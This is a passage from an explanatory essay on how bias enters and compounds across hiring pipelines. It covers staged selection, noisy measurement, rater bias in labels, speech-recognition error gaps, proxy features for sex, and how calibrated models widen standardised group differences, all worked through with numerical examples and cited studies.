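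| Stage repaired | Group a accepted | Group b accepted | Final gap | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 66.6% | 19.4 | 0 |
| First stage | 86% | 77.4% | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Reviewer | 86% | 74% | 12 | 7.4 |
| First stage and reviewer | 86% | 86% | 0 | 19.4 |
| Shared model | 95% | 72% | 23 | −3.6 |

Repairing only the first stage removes 10.8 points, and repairing only the reviewer's stage removes 7.4. Together these make 18.2 points, 1.2 fewer than the 19.4 removed by repairing both stages. The difference corresponds to six qualified people in group b, on average, who would be accepted only if both stages were repaired. If the company repairs only the first stage, the reviewer rejects them, and if it repairs only the reviewer's stage, they never reach the review as positives.

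The credit for these six people depends on which repair comes first. If the company starts with the first stage, that repair removes 10.8 points and stopping the reviewer removes another 8.6. In the opposite order, stopping the reviewer removes 7.4 and repairing the first stage removes 12. Averaging the two orders gives 11.4 points for the first stage and 8 for the reviewer, which sum to the full 19.4. These averages are a way to share blame, and they don't predict the effect of either repair in a particular order.

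Subtracting successive gaps doesn't solve the problem either. The gap was 15 points after the first stage, but repairing that stage removes only 10.8 points from the final gap, because the later stages shrink the difference. The model multiplies it by 0.8 and the reviewer by 0.9 (15 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 10.8).

The shared model treats both groups alike, so it is not a source of bias. Removing its errors helps qualified people in both groups, but it helps group a more, so the gap widens to 23 points. The model's noise had been masking part of the bias from the first stage. A developer who judged repairs only by the final gap would reject a change that helps qualified people in both groups.

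### When people drop out

In a chain of channels, every message that goes in produces something at the other end. Hiring often works differently, because people who fail an early stage get no score at later ones. This changes who is being compared. Suppose a company tests 100 people from each group:

| Group | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| b | 90 | 2 | 8 |

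The total variation distance between the groups is 6 percentage points. The company then applies a group-blind rule that rejects everyone with a low score. Among the ten people left in each group, 20% of group a and 80% of group b have high scores. The distance is now 60 points, so the rule seems to have multiplied it by ten.

The inequality still holds if everyone stays in the calculation and "rejected" counts as an outcome, which keeps the distance at 6 points. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) also treats "not selected" as an outcome. But a developer who has interview scores only for interviewees will see the 60 points, and could easily conclude that the interview created a difference that already existed.

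Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, asked whether a series of fair stages makes a fair process. They define "fair" narrowly, by the share of qualified people accepted in each group. A stage has a fairness factor of 1 + ε if the minority's acceptance rate is at least 1 + ε times the majority's. In hiring, where only interviewees can get the job, a qualified applicant's chance of getting it is the chance of an interview multiplied by the chance of success after one, so the factors of the two stages multiply. For example, factors of 1.2 and 1.5 guarantee at least 1.8 overall.

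In their illustration, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs at a company, and equal shares of both groups are qualified. With no adjustment, the company interviews 18 majority and 2 minority applicants and hires an average of 1.8 and 0.2. If it triples the minority's relative chance of an interview, it interviews 15 and 5 and hires an average of 1.5 and 0.5. Tripling the relative chance at the hiring stage instead leads to the same average hires. If the company triples the minority's relative chance at the interview stage and cuts it to a third at the hiring stage, it still interviews 5 minority applicants but hires an average of 0.2, the same as with no adjustment.

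If a process only filters people, the developer can therefore divide responsibility neatly among the stages, provided they use ratios rather than differences. The three-stage example doesn't allow this because its model also restores some people the first stage rejected.

The multiplication applies only if both stages are fair to people who are qualified for the job. In a real company, whoever selects the interviewees may be judging something else, such as the quality of a résumé. Suppose that 100 people in each group can do the job, and that 90 of them in the majority and 60 in the minority have good résumés, perhaps because fewer people in the minority had help writing one. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and hires every interviewee who can do the job. Each stage is fair by its own standard, since everyone who meets that standard is accepted. But 90% of capable people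 in the majority get a job, compared with 60% in the minority.

The hiring stage cannot make up for this, because the missing people never reach it. Bower and colleagues note that if only one or two minority applicants get interviews, hiring all of them may still not make the result fair.

### Fair selection and unfair teams

Dwork and colleagues showed that two fair stages can be unfair in combination, even when both use the same standard. Their definition of fairness applies to individuals and requires that people who are similar in the relevant respect have similar chances of each outcome. When a system judges people repeatedly but independently, small departures from this rule add up gradually. But if later judgements depend on who else is still in the process, the combined result can be arbitrarily unfair.

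In their example, a company divides equally able applicants into a red team and a blue team, then tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. The selection is fair because everyone has a 50% chance. A year later, a manager promotes everyone if the red team was hired and nobody if the blue team was. The promotion is fair within the team because the manager treats all its members alike. But at the outset, each red applicant had a 50% chance of being promoted, and each blue applicant had none. Among those hired, the chance of promotion is 100% for red team members and 0% for blue.

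If the red team consists of men and the blue team of women, this becomes a difference between men and women. That is consistent with the data processing inequality, even though the hiring rates were equal and the manager looked only at the team, because the first stage's output includes each hired person's team, which identifies their sex. A record of only "hired" or "not hired" omits the information that later determines the promotion.

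This can happen without anyone intending it. Dwork and colleagues compare two teams of five people, with average qualifications of 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one policy, each team divides a fixed bonus pool of 100, giving more to its best members. Under the other, everyone on a team gets the same bonus, based on the team's average qualification.

| Person | Team | Qualification | Share of fixed pool | Equal team bonus |
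|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Stronger | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | Stronger | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | Weaker | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| George | Weaker | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but she gets much less from the fixed pool because she has an equally strong teammate. George gets more than Bob, who is better qualified. Equal team bonuses favor Alice and Bob.

A company that has had trouble keeping talented minority staff might put them on the same team so that they can support one another. If it then divides a fixed bonus pool within each team or promotes each team's best member, these employees will compete with one another while talented majority staff stand out elsewhere. Making each of them the star of a weaker team solves that problem, but they then lose under equal team bonuses. Even if all teams have the same average quality, a malicious company could give nearly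 every minority employee a slightly better majority teammate, so that minority employees would hardly ever come first.

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to design the first stage so that similar people have similar chances of being selected and of joining each kind of team. If the later stage ignores a person's teammates, fair selection is enough. Booth and colleagues' shortlist falls between these cases, because reaching the top 10% depends on everyone else's scores. A fixed table of probabilities still describes the decision well, since one person among 511 applicants hardly moves the cut-off, but it would not if five finalists were competing for one job.

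### Noise that affects one group more

Even without drop-outs or teams, unequal noise at an early stage limits what any later stage can do. Van Rooyen compares two channels for reporting whether a person is qualified. The decision-maker who receives the report doesn't know the person's group. Suppose the groups are the same size and half of each is qualified. The first channel gets 10% of reports wrong in both groups. The second makes no errors in group a and gets 20% wrong in group b. If the decision-maker follows the reports, the overall error rate is 10% with either channel.

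Separation requires equal error rates in both groups. With the first channel, the decision-maker can still follow the reports and be wrong 10% of the time. With the second, unqualified people in group a always get a negative report, while 20% of those in group b get a positive one. The only way to give unqualified people in both groups the same chance of acceptance is to accept people with positive and negative reports at the same rate, which means ignoring the reports and raises the error rate to 50%.

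This collapse depends on requiring exact equality. Van Rooyen's framework also covers approximate requirements, and if acceptance rates may differ by five percentage points, the best rule in this example has an error rate of 40%. A decision-maker who knew the applicant's group could do better by deliberately reversing 20% of group a's reports. This would satisfy separation exactly with an error rate of 20%, but it would do so by making the accurately assessed group as badly off as the other.

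The more general result of *Beyond Blackwell* is that adding noise to the data never helps a decision-maker, even one who may use only rules that meet a fairness requirement. Van Rooyen's result concerns the best accuracy achievable while meeting that requirement. It is consistent with the three-stage example, where noise in the shared model reduced the gap, because noise can reduce a gap and still leave the decision-maker with worse options.

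Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, study the same problem with scores instead of yes-or-no reports. They build on Friedler and colleagues' construct and observed spaces, and suppose that the step between them is noisier for a disadvantaged group, which makes qualified and unqualified people in that group harder to tell apart. They measure how easily the two can be told apart, which they call *separability*, by Chernoff information, which can be used to approximate the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve.

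In their example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 throughout. "Noisier" thus means here that the two kinds of people are closer together, not that the scores are more spread out. With equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people, the most accurate cut-off is halfway between their averages. The error rates follow from the normal distribution:

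| Group and cut-off | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged, 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged, 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Advantaged, 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |

The most accurate cut-offs reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. The company can equalise these rates by lowering the cut-off for the disadvantaged group or raising it for the advantaged group, but either change makes the assessment less accurate for the group whose cut-off moves. Dutta and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever separability differs between the groups, and that no classifier using the same features can raise the disadvantaged group's separability.

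Dutta and colleagues also prove that some ideal set of data always exists for which the fairer cut-off is the most accurate one. In the exam example, a cut-off of 2 would be the most accurate for the disadvantaged group if its unqualified members averaged 0, as they do in the other group. They conclude that developers should not measure accuracy against biased data. The warning is sensible, but proving that ideal data exist doesn't show that they describe the real applicants. Several sets can meet the conditions, and the observed scores are not enough to identify the right one. The argument also assumes that the labels are correct, so it covers only bias in the features.

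New information can help. Dutta and colleagues show that adding a feature increases a group's separability if and only if it provides information about qualification that the existing features do not. In the exam example, they add a second measurement for the disadvantaged group, on which qualified people average 2 and unqualified people average 1. Using it together with the exam would reduce the lowest achievable error rate from 6.7% to about 5.7%. A feature calculated only from the exam score would not reduce it.

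## Labels and features: bias that enters before training

A model learns from labels and features, and either can contain errors that differ between groups before training begins. Labels are harder to check because nobody can observe the quality they describe.

### How raters shape the labels

Tay and colleagues describe two ways labels can favour one group. The scale may be biased. If a conscientiousness questionnaire asks mostly about things men do more often, men will score higher than equally conscientious women. Or the raters may be biased, judging women more severely because of a stereotype.

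Labels can be biased even if the group averages are equal. Suppose raters want more evidence before they move a woman away from the middle of the scale. Men who deserve scores of 2, 3 and 4 get those scores, while women who deserve the same get 2.5, 3 and 3.5. If each deserved score is equally common within each sex, both sexes average 3. But the best women lose half a point, which puts them at a disadvantage when they compete with the best men for a place on the shortlist.

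Some rating habits only add noise. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had four professional recruiters rate about 1,000 recorded job interviews. The recruiters tended to give higher scores as the working day went on, but they saw the applicants in random order, so the drift did not favour any group.

Recruiters may also have a more worrying habit of forming an impression early and sticking to it. The recruiters' scores for the second to fifth answers correlated with their score for the first at above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for an AI tool that scored the same answers. Avery and colleagues take this as a sign of the habit, which is plausible, although good applicants may simply answer every question well. If recruiters do work this way, a reaction to someone's accent in the first minute could affect all five scores.

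The usual remedies include training the raters and averaging their scores. In frame-of-reference training, for example, raters score the same sample answers and discuss their differences until they share a standard. Developers then often judge the labels by how well the raters agree. When all four recruiters rated the same 100 applicants, their scores correlated at 0.66. If r is the correlation between two raters, the averages of two panels of k raters should correlate at

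kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.66 and three raters on each panel, the result is 0.85. This high agreement doesn't rule out bias, because raters who share a stereotype will also agree. Training the raters can even spread a shared error if the reference scores for the sample answers already contain it.

### When a model copies the raters

Suppose men and women are equally conscientious, with a true average of 3.5 on a five-point scale, but raters mark every woman half a point too low. Suppose also that the features include vocal pitch and other clues that together reveal everyone's sex, and that the model learns to reproduce the ratings exactly.

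| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average rating | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Model's average score | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Score minus rating | 0 | 0 |
| Score minus truth | 0 | −0.5 |

Comparing the model's scores with the ratings reveals no error for either sex, as with any model that copies its labels. If a developer added half a point to every woman's score, all the scores would be right, but the model would seem to favour women by half a point when compared with the ratings.

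Labels can also lead to bias even when every rating is accurate. Tay and colleagues consider a training sample in which the men are more conscientious than the women. A model can then improve its predictions by treating a low voice as a sign of conscientiousness, and it will keep doing so with applicants even if the men and women among them are equally conscientious. They suggest training on equal numbers of men and women, with the same distribution of ratings for each.

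This removes the accidental association, but only if the ratings are right. If raters mark women half a point too low, a woman is half a point more conscientious than a man with the same rating. A model trained on such a sample would still learn that a woman needs better answers than a man to get the same score.

### Checking ratings without the true scores

Psychometricians can look for this kind of problem by testing for differential item functioning. Since nobody knows who is equal on the construct, the simplest tests compare men and women with the same total score and check whether their results differ on any one item.

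Suppose an interview has five questions, each scored from 1 to 5, and the test compares men and women whose scores total 15. The table shows their average scores in two cases. In the first, raters take half a point off women's answers to a question about stress. In the second, they take half a point off every answer women give.

| | Men | Women, stress answer marked down | Women, all answers marked down |
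|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total they deserve | 15 | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| Score on the stress question | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Score on each other question | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The test works in the first case, because women score 0.4 points lower than men on the stress question. In the second case it finds nothing, because it compares women who deserve 17.5 with men who deserve 15, and they have the same score on every question. The test can therefore find an error that is concentrated in a few items, but not one that affects all items equally. Raters who let a first impression affect the whole interview would make roughly the second kind of error.

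A basic objection to treating raters as a channel is that there is no error-free measure of conscientiousness to compare with their ratings. An engineer, by contrast, can measure the errors on a telephone line by sending a known message.

Tay and colleagues reply that this is partly an empirical question that researchers can test one measure at a time. For example, earlier research found that two common personality questionnaires, the Mini-IPIP and the Big Five Inventory, measure men and women equivalently. They also argue that if nobody could establish that a measure was even roughly unbiased, psychologists could not compare groups at all, which they consider untenable. This second argument is weak because that conclusion could be true even if it is unwelcome.

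A better reply is that several imperfect kinds of evidence can support one another. The *Standards* ask for evidence about a test's content, how people arrive at their responses, how the items relate to one another and how the scores relate to other measures. For interview ratings, a developer could check whether the questions concern the job, ask raters for their reasons, test for differential item functioning, and see whether men and women with equal ratings later perform equally well at work. Each check can mislead, but serious bias is less likely if the ratings pass all the checks and the checks have different weaknesses. The reply fails to the extent that the checks share a weakness. For instance, supervisors who judge performance at work may hold the same stereotypes as the raters.

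An experiment can avoid the problem for one step of the pipeline. A researcher could give the same transcript to many raters, choosing at random whether each copy has a man's or a woman's name on it. Any systematic difference between the two sets of ratings must then come from the name. The researcher doesn't need to know how conscientious the speaker is, because the answers are identical. But the experiment measures the effect of only one clue, and it doesn't cover anything that happened before someone wrote the transcript.

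### Recruiters and an AI tool on the same interviews

Without a constant like the identical transcript, the apparent direction of a bias can depend on the choice of reference. Avery and colleagues advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 3,296 people applied. They invited about three quarters of the applicants, chosen at random, to record answers to five questions on a commercial platform, and 40% of those invited did so.

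The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the platform's AI tool used only transcripts. Both used the same rubric to score qualities such as communication and adaptability. The tool's developer had trained it on human ratings of earlier interviews, with two or three experts scoring each answer. The table gives the average scores of the 1,019 applicants in the main analysis, in standard deviations from the overall average.

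| Scored by | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.145 | −0.105 | 0.250 |
| Recruiters | −0.070 | 0.043 | −0.113 |

The AI tool's gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The recruiters' gap is less certain, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 8% of the time.

A developer who treats the recruiters' scores as ground truth will conclude that the AI tool favours women by about 0.36 standard deviations (0.250 + 0.113), while one who treats the tool's scores as ground truth will conclude that the recruiters favour men by the same amount. Someone who assumes men and women interviewed equally well will think the recruiters and the tool are both biased, in opposite directions.

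The pattern was similar for race. The AI tool scored applicants from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, 0.19 standard deviations higher than White and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. These differences affect who advances. Men were 59% of the applicants, but 48% of the AI tool's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters'.

The scores alone don't show whether the recruiters or the AI tool judged the candidates more accurately. The recruiters may have held women's voices or appearance against them. But a voice may carry relevant information about communication that a transcript omits, and the AI tool had learned from a different set of raters. Having other recruiters rate only the transcripts would help separate these explanations. The women may also have actually interviewed better. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men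 to complete the recorded interview, and those who did may have been unusually motivated.

As a third reference, Avery and colleagues looked for the applicants on LinkedIn a year later, found about 80% of them, and checked who had a new job or role. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores were used together, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9, so the recruiters' scores added little to what the AI score already predicted. Both were weak predictors, however, with the AI scores accounting for 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role and the recruiters' scores for 0.6%.

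A score can rank women accurately against one another and still be too high for all of them, so better prediction doesn't show which way the scores are biased. Avery and colleagues found no sign that the scores predicted better for one sex than the other, but they tested how steeply the chance of a job rises with the score, not whether men and women with the same score did equally well. Even that comparison would depend on later employers' hiring decisions, which may also have been biased.

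### From the construct to the features

Ground truth is the first of four sources of data bias in Tay and colleagues' framework. The other three affect how the construct is reflected in the features.

The first of these is the platform, because people may show different personalities in different places, such as being outgoing on social media and quiet at work. Tay and colleagues suggest that many Black Americans use Twitter to express a shared identity more than White Americans do, so equally extraverted people from the two groups might not seem equally extraverted there. To remove such a mismatch, a developer can train the model on ratings of personality as it appears on the platform. But the model then measures how people seem on that platform. A model that predicts how conscientious people seem in interviews is less useful to an employer who wants to know how they will behave at work.

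Bias can also enter through behavioural expression, when people with the same personality behave differently. Research on job interviews has found that women smile and nod more than men. If women are no more agreeable than men in a given pool of applicants, a model that treats smiles as a sign of agreeableness may overrate them. Tay and colleagues recommend having people count the smiles, because software might add errors of its own. Counting by hand is feasible for a few behaviours but not for thousands of features.

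The last source of bias is feature computation, which can produce different features from the same behaviour. The slow connections that hamper interviewers can also make the software's measurements less reliable. Errors can also build up when one program feeds another. A speech recogniser may pass its transcript to a program that scores how positive the words are, and a personality model may then use that score. Simple word lists can also introduce bias. The ratings in one widely used list of emotional words came from students in an introductory psychology course at a single university, and other people may react to the words differently.

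Tay and colleagues propose checking these sources in order, each time comparing groups with equal ground-truth scores. The order is sensible, because a difference in smiling means little unless the groups are equally agreeable. But it makes every later check depend on the ratings, which are the hardest part to verify. Suppose raters mark women half a point too low for conscientiousness. Women with the same ratings as men are then more conscientious than those men, and their better organised answers will look like a bias in behavioural expression. A developer who followed the advice to exclude biased behaviours would discard evidence that favours the women.

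### Errors in speech recognition

Feature computing has an advantage here, because a developer can compare the features directly with the recorded behaviour. For speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If someone says ten words and the transcript gets one wrong, omits one and adds one, the rate is 0.3.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Even Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had error rates of 0.27 and 0.15, respectively. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women. If transcripts with an error rate above 0.5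 are considered unusable, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those of White speakers.

Much of the gap seems to come from dialect. Among the Black speakers, those in Rochester, New York, used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English and had a median error rate of 0.20, close to the 0.18 for White speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where such features were about four times as frequent, the median error rate was 0.38. The Rochester and Princeville recordings came from the same collection, but those of White speakers came from a separate one, so differences in sound quality might explain part of the gap between Black and White speakers.

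Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the source of the gap. A typical recogniser of the time combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words each group used. The researchers had no access to the companies' language models, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' words better overall than the White speakers'. The recognition gap was just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the acoustic models. The experiment with names on transcripts uses the same reasoning, since it keeps the words fixed and changes only the clue to group.

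Grammar may matter as well. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five open systems on conversational speech, and all five made more errors when speakers left out a form of "be", as in "she tired". Their error rates ranged from 28.5% to 56.4%. The systems are small or older, so the figures do not represent the best current products. The smallest was the most accurate, probably because its training data were much larger and more varied.

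A newer speech recogniser can be worse for some speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The systems were reliable for mainstream US English, but error rates for minority accents were sometimes higher in a newer system than in its predecessor, by as much as 65 percentage points. A company that updates its recogniser therefore needs to measure the gap between accents again.

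Speech recognition is already part of hiring. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*, Koenecke pointed to HireVue, a company whose software transcribes and scores recorded interviews for many large employers. HireVue's chief science officer replied that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related skills, not on race or appearance. This does not answer the concern about transcripts, because a scoring model that ignores race can still receive less accurate transcripts of some applicants' answers.

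Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe a faulty transcript as a hidden mark against the applicant, though whether it changes the final score depends on the features and the model. They also point out that some systems interrupt speakers to ask for clarification. An applicant who has to keep repeating herself may seem less confident. The recogniser's errors can therefore affect her behaviour as well as the transcript, and human raters will see the change in her behaviour too.

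### Why leaving out sex does not remove it

The better the other features reveal a person's sex, the more of the raters' error a model can copy without a column for sex. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of women and men, 90% of the women and 10% of the men have high voices, and pitch is unrelated to conscientiousness. As before, women and men are equally conscientious on average, but raters give men an average score of 3.5 and women 3.0.

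People with high voices, nine in ten of whom are women, then have an average rating of 3.05, while people with low voices average 3.45. A model that learns these two averages gives women 3.09 on average and men 3.41, so it passes on 0.32 of the raters' half-point error even though it has no record of anyone's sex. It also gives men with high voices 0.4 points less than men with low voices, an error that the raters did not make.

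Deleting pitch may not be enough either, because many weak clues can replace a strong one. If 25 independent clues each indicate a person's sex correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time. Real clues overlap, so reaching that accuracy would take more of them, but Booth and colleagues' pipeline had thousands of features.

Tay and colleagues would exclude a feature such as low pitch if it raised men's dominance scores when the ground truth showed no difference between the sexes, but they would keep features that reflect a real difference. To find features that may be biased, they suggest retraining the model without a feature and checking whether the gap between groups shrinks. This test can't identify a biased feature by itself, because removing a feature that reflects a real difference also shrinks the gap.

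A developer can estimate how much the features reveal about group by training a separate model to predict it and testing that model on new people. The information is at least the uncertainty about group beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains:

I(A;X) ≥ H(A) − average of −log₂(probability given to the person's actual group)

Here A is the group, X is the features and H(A) is one bit for two groups of equal size. If a model predicts the group from the features with 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, the features contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the group. They may contain more, because a better model might extract information that this one doesn't.

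How much information a model can extract from features depends on its type. Suppose half of women have both of two speech habits and half have neither, while half of men have only the first habit and half have only the second. Each habit is equally common in both sexes, so a model that adds up points for each habit learns nothing about sex. A decision tree that checks both habits can identify everyone's sex. Shannon's measure is one bit for either model, but the *usable information*, which is what a given class of models can extract, is zero for models that add up points and one bit for decision trees.

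*DispaRisk* (Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala, 2024) applies this idea to labels instead of group membership. It takes the best model it can find in a class, calculates each person's remaining uncertainty as −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct label, and compares the groups' averages. In the paper's example, credit scores largely determine whether urban applicants get a loan, while the outcome for rural applicants depends on combinations of features that a simple model can't capture. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.8 for every urban applicant and 0.5 for every rural one, the averages would be 0.32 bits and 1 bit. A more flexible class of models might narrow that gap, and a developer could check this before choosing the final model.

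Vasquez and colleagues tested the method on census records, photographs and tweets, using four classes of models for each. They report that the differences in uncertainty generally tracked the disparities in the trained models' predictions. Four classes per dataset are not much evidence, and their account of the census results is inconsistent, because they describe the same type of neural network first as the most likely to amplify the disparity and later as the one that reduces it most.

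The method also relies on the labels being accurate. If raters take half a point off every woman's score and the model can tell a speaker's sex from the voice, it can predict women's ratings as easily as men's. The difference in uncertainty would then be close to zero, even though every woman's label was wrong.

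## The prediction stage: what a trained model does to group differences

A trained model turns a new applicant's features into a score. Errors in the features enter the score directly, while the raters' errors reach it through the formula the model learned from their ratings.

The usual measures at this stage compare scores with ratings, so a model that copies biased ratings passes all of them.

### Comparing scores with ratings

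Booth and colleagues check whether scores follow ratings equally closely in both groups:

difference in correlation = r(women) − r(men)

Here r is the Spearman correlation between score and rating within a group, chosen because it depends only on people's ranks and applicants compete for places in a ranking.

They also calculate the standardised mean difference, d, for the ratings and again for the scores:

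d = (men's mean − women's mean) / s

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

The n's are the numbers of men and women, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within each sex. If d is larger for the scores than for the ratings, the standardised gap has widened.

With a cut-off that turns both ratings and scores into "pass" or "fail", a developer can also compare two rates between groups:

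true positive rate = people passed by both raters and model / people passed by the raters

false positive rate = people passed only by the model / people failed by the raters

If both rates are the same for men and women, separation holds, with the ratings standing in for the construct.

Each measure misses some kinds of error. Suppose men's and women's ratings both follow a normal distribution with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 5. The men's scores equal their ratings, so the correlation between the two is 1, the men's true positive rate is 100% and their false positive rate is 0%. The table shows the effects of four kinds of error in the women's assessments.

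| Error | Women's correlation | Change in d | Women's true positive rate | Women's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores half a point too low | 1 | +0.5 | 42% | 0% |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 68% | 16% |
| Scores pulled halfway towards 4 | 1 | 0 | 14% | 0% |
| Ratings half a point too low, and the model copies them | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The correlation misses any error that leaves the women in the right order. The change in d misses errors that cancel out on average, such as scores that are too low for the best women and too high for the weakest. The true positive rate reveals all three of the model's errors at the cut-off used here. With a cut-off of 4, however, the scores pulled halfway towards 4 would stay on the correct side, and both rates would look perfect.

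Tay and colleagues suggest fitting a line that predicts the score from the rating, separately for each group. A constant error moves one group's line up or down, and compression flattens it, so comparing the lines reveals both without a cut-off. Extra random error widens the scatter around the line.

Comparing correlations between predictions and ratings can also produce false alarms, because the correlations can differ between groups even when the model's errors are the same size. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for everyone, but the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 for men and 0.5 for women. The correlation is then 0.71 for men and 0.45 for women. Tay and colleagues warn about this effect, which psychologists call range restriction.

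### How an accurate model can widen a gap

The change in d can raise a subtler problem, because a model that is right on average can still widen a standardised gap. A model is calibrated if, among people who get a particular score, the average rating equals that score. Each rating is then the score plus an error unrelated to the score, so the covariance between ratings and scores equals the variance of the scores. It follows that

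r = covariance / (s_rating × s_score) = s_score² / (s_rating × s_score) = s_score / s_rating

and therefore

s_score = r × s_rating

A calibrated model's scores vary less than the ratings unless its predictions are perfect. If the features contain little information about someone, the best guess is close to the average.

Now suppose that the model is calibrated among men and among women separately, with the same r for both. Each sex's average score then equals its average rating, so the gap in points stays the same while the spread shrinks:

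d(scores) = gap / (r × s_rating) = d(ratings) / r

For example, if men's ratings average 4.1 and women's 3.9, with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.2. At r = 0.5, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the same gap gives a d of 0.4. Real models follow this rule only approximately. Booth and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own pipeline, where the ratings ranged from 1 to 7 but the scores only from about 3 to 6.

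It is tempting to dismiss the larger d as an artefact of the narrower scale. However, stretching the scores back to their original spread would double the gap in points as well, and d would remain 0.4. The widening also corresponds to a real difference in how the model scores individuals. Take a man and a woman who both have a rating of 5. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, people with a given rating get an average score of

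group average + r² × (rating − group average)

This gives 4.325 for such men and 4.175 for such women. Because the features are only partly informative, the scores fall back towards each sex's average, which is lower for women. This is bias by Tay and colleagues' definition, because people with the same ground truth get different scores. Yet sufficiency holds, since men and women with the same score have the same average rating. A company could cite sufficiency to defend the model, and a rejected woman could still reasonably object to it.

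The gap doesn't always survive in full. More generally,

d(scores) / d(ratings) = share of the mean gap that remains / share of the spread that remains

If the features contained no trace of sex, and men and women behaved alike, the gap would disappear. At the other extreme, the model in the earlier example that used only vocal pitch kept 64% of the half-point gap in the ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 within each sex, the model would keep only 12% of that spread, so d would rise from 0.5 to about 2.7.

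Good average performance doesn't guarantee correct group averages either. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) tested models that predict how much a treatment will help each person. Even when the predictions were unbiased for individuals overall, they understated the effect in the larger group and overstated it in the smaller one. The models are trained to fit the whole population as closely as possible, which doesn't make the errors cancel within each group.

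This is consistent with the data processing inequality, under which a model's scores can reveal no more about sex than the features it receives. The scores can reveal more about sex than the ratings do because the ratings are not an input when the model scores an applicant. With normal distributions, raising d from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the total variation distance between the sexes from 8 to 16 percentage points. Features that include vocal pitch separate the sexes by far more than 16 points.

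Current language models also commonly produce compressed scores. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash inferred personality from people's Reddit posts. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.38 to 0.41 times that of the users' questionnaire scores. If such a model reproduced the full gap between men and women, d would be about 2.5 times as large. Ye and colleagues attribute the compression to training that rewards typical and socially desirable answers. Calibration is probably not the cause, since nobody had fitted these models to the questionnaires.

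They did not test for differences between men and women. But when the same models simulated participants in psychology experiments, their estimates of d between experimental conditions were off by 1.25 to 3.9 on average, compared with 0.22 for a model trained to match the spread of human answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) likewise describes large replication studies in which language models produced bigger effects, on average, than people did.

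### Can a trained model be a source of bias?

Booth and colleagues argue that a model cannot add bias to what came from the training data if it stops changing after training. Once a random forest, a linear regression or a neural network has finished training, the same features always produce the same score. Such a model has no agency and no memory of earlier applicants, so they conclude that the source of any bias must be upstream.

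The data processing inequality implies that a group-blind model cannot produce biased scores from unbiased features. But being fixed and deterministic does not prevent a model from producing biased scores. For example, a fixed rule that subtracts a point for a high voice treats identical features identically but still penalises women.

The argument also seems to conflict with one of Booth and colleagues' examples of an upstream source of bias, facial-expression software that is less accurate for people with darker skin. Such software is often itself a trained neural network that no longer changes. If it can be a source of bias when it measures smiles, it is hard to see why a similar program could not be one when it scores hireability.

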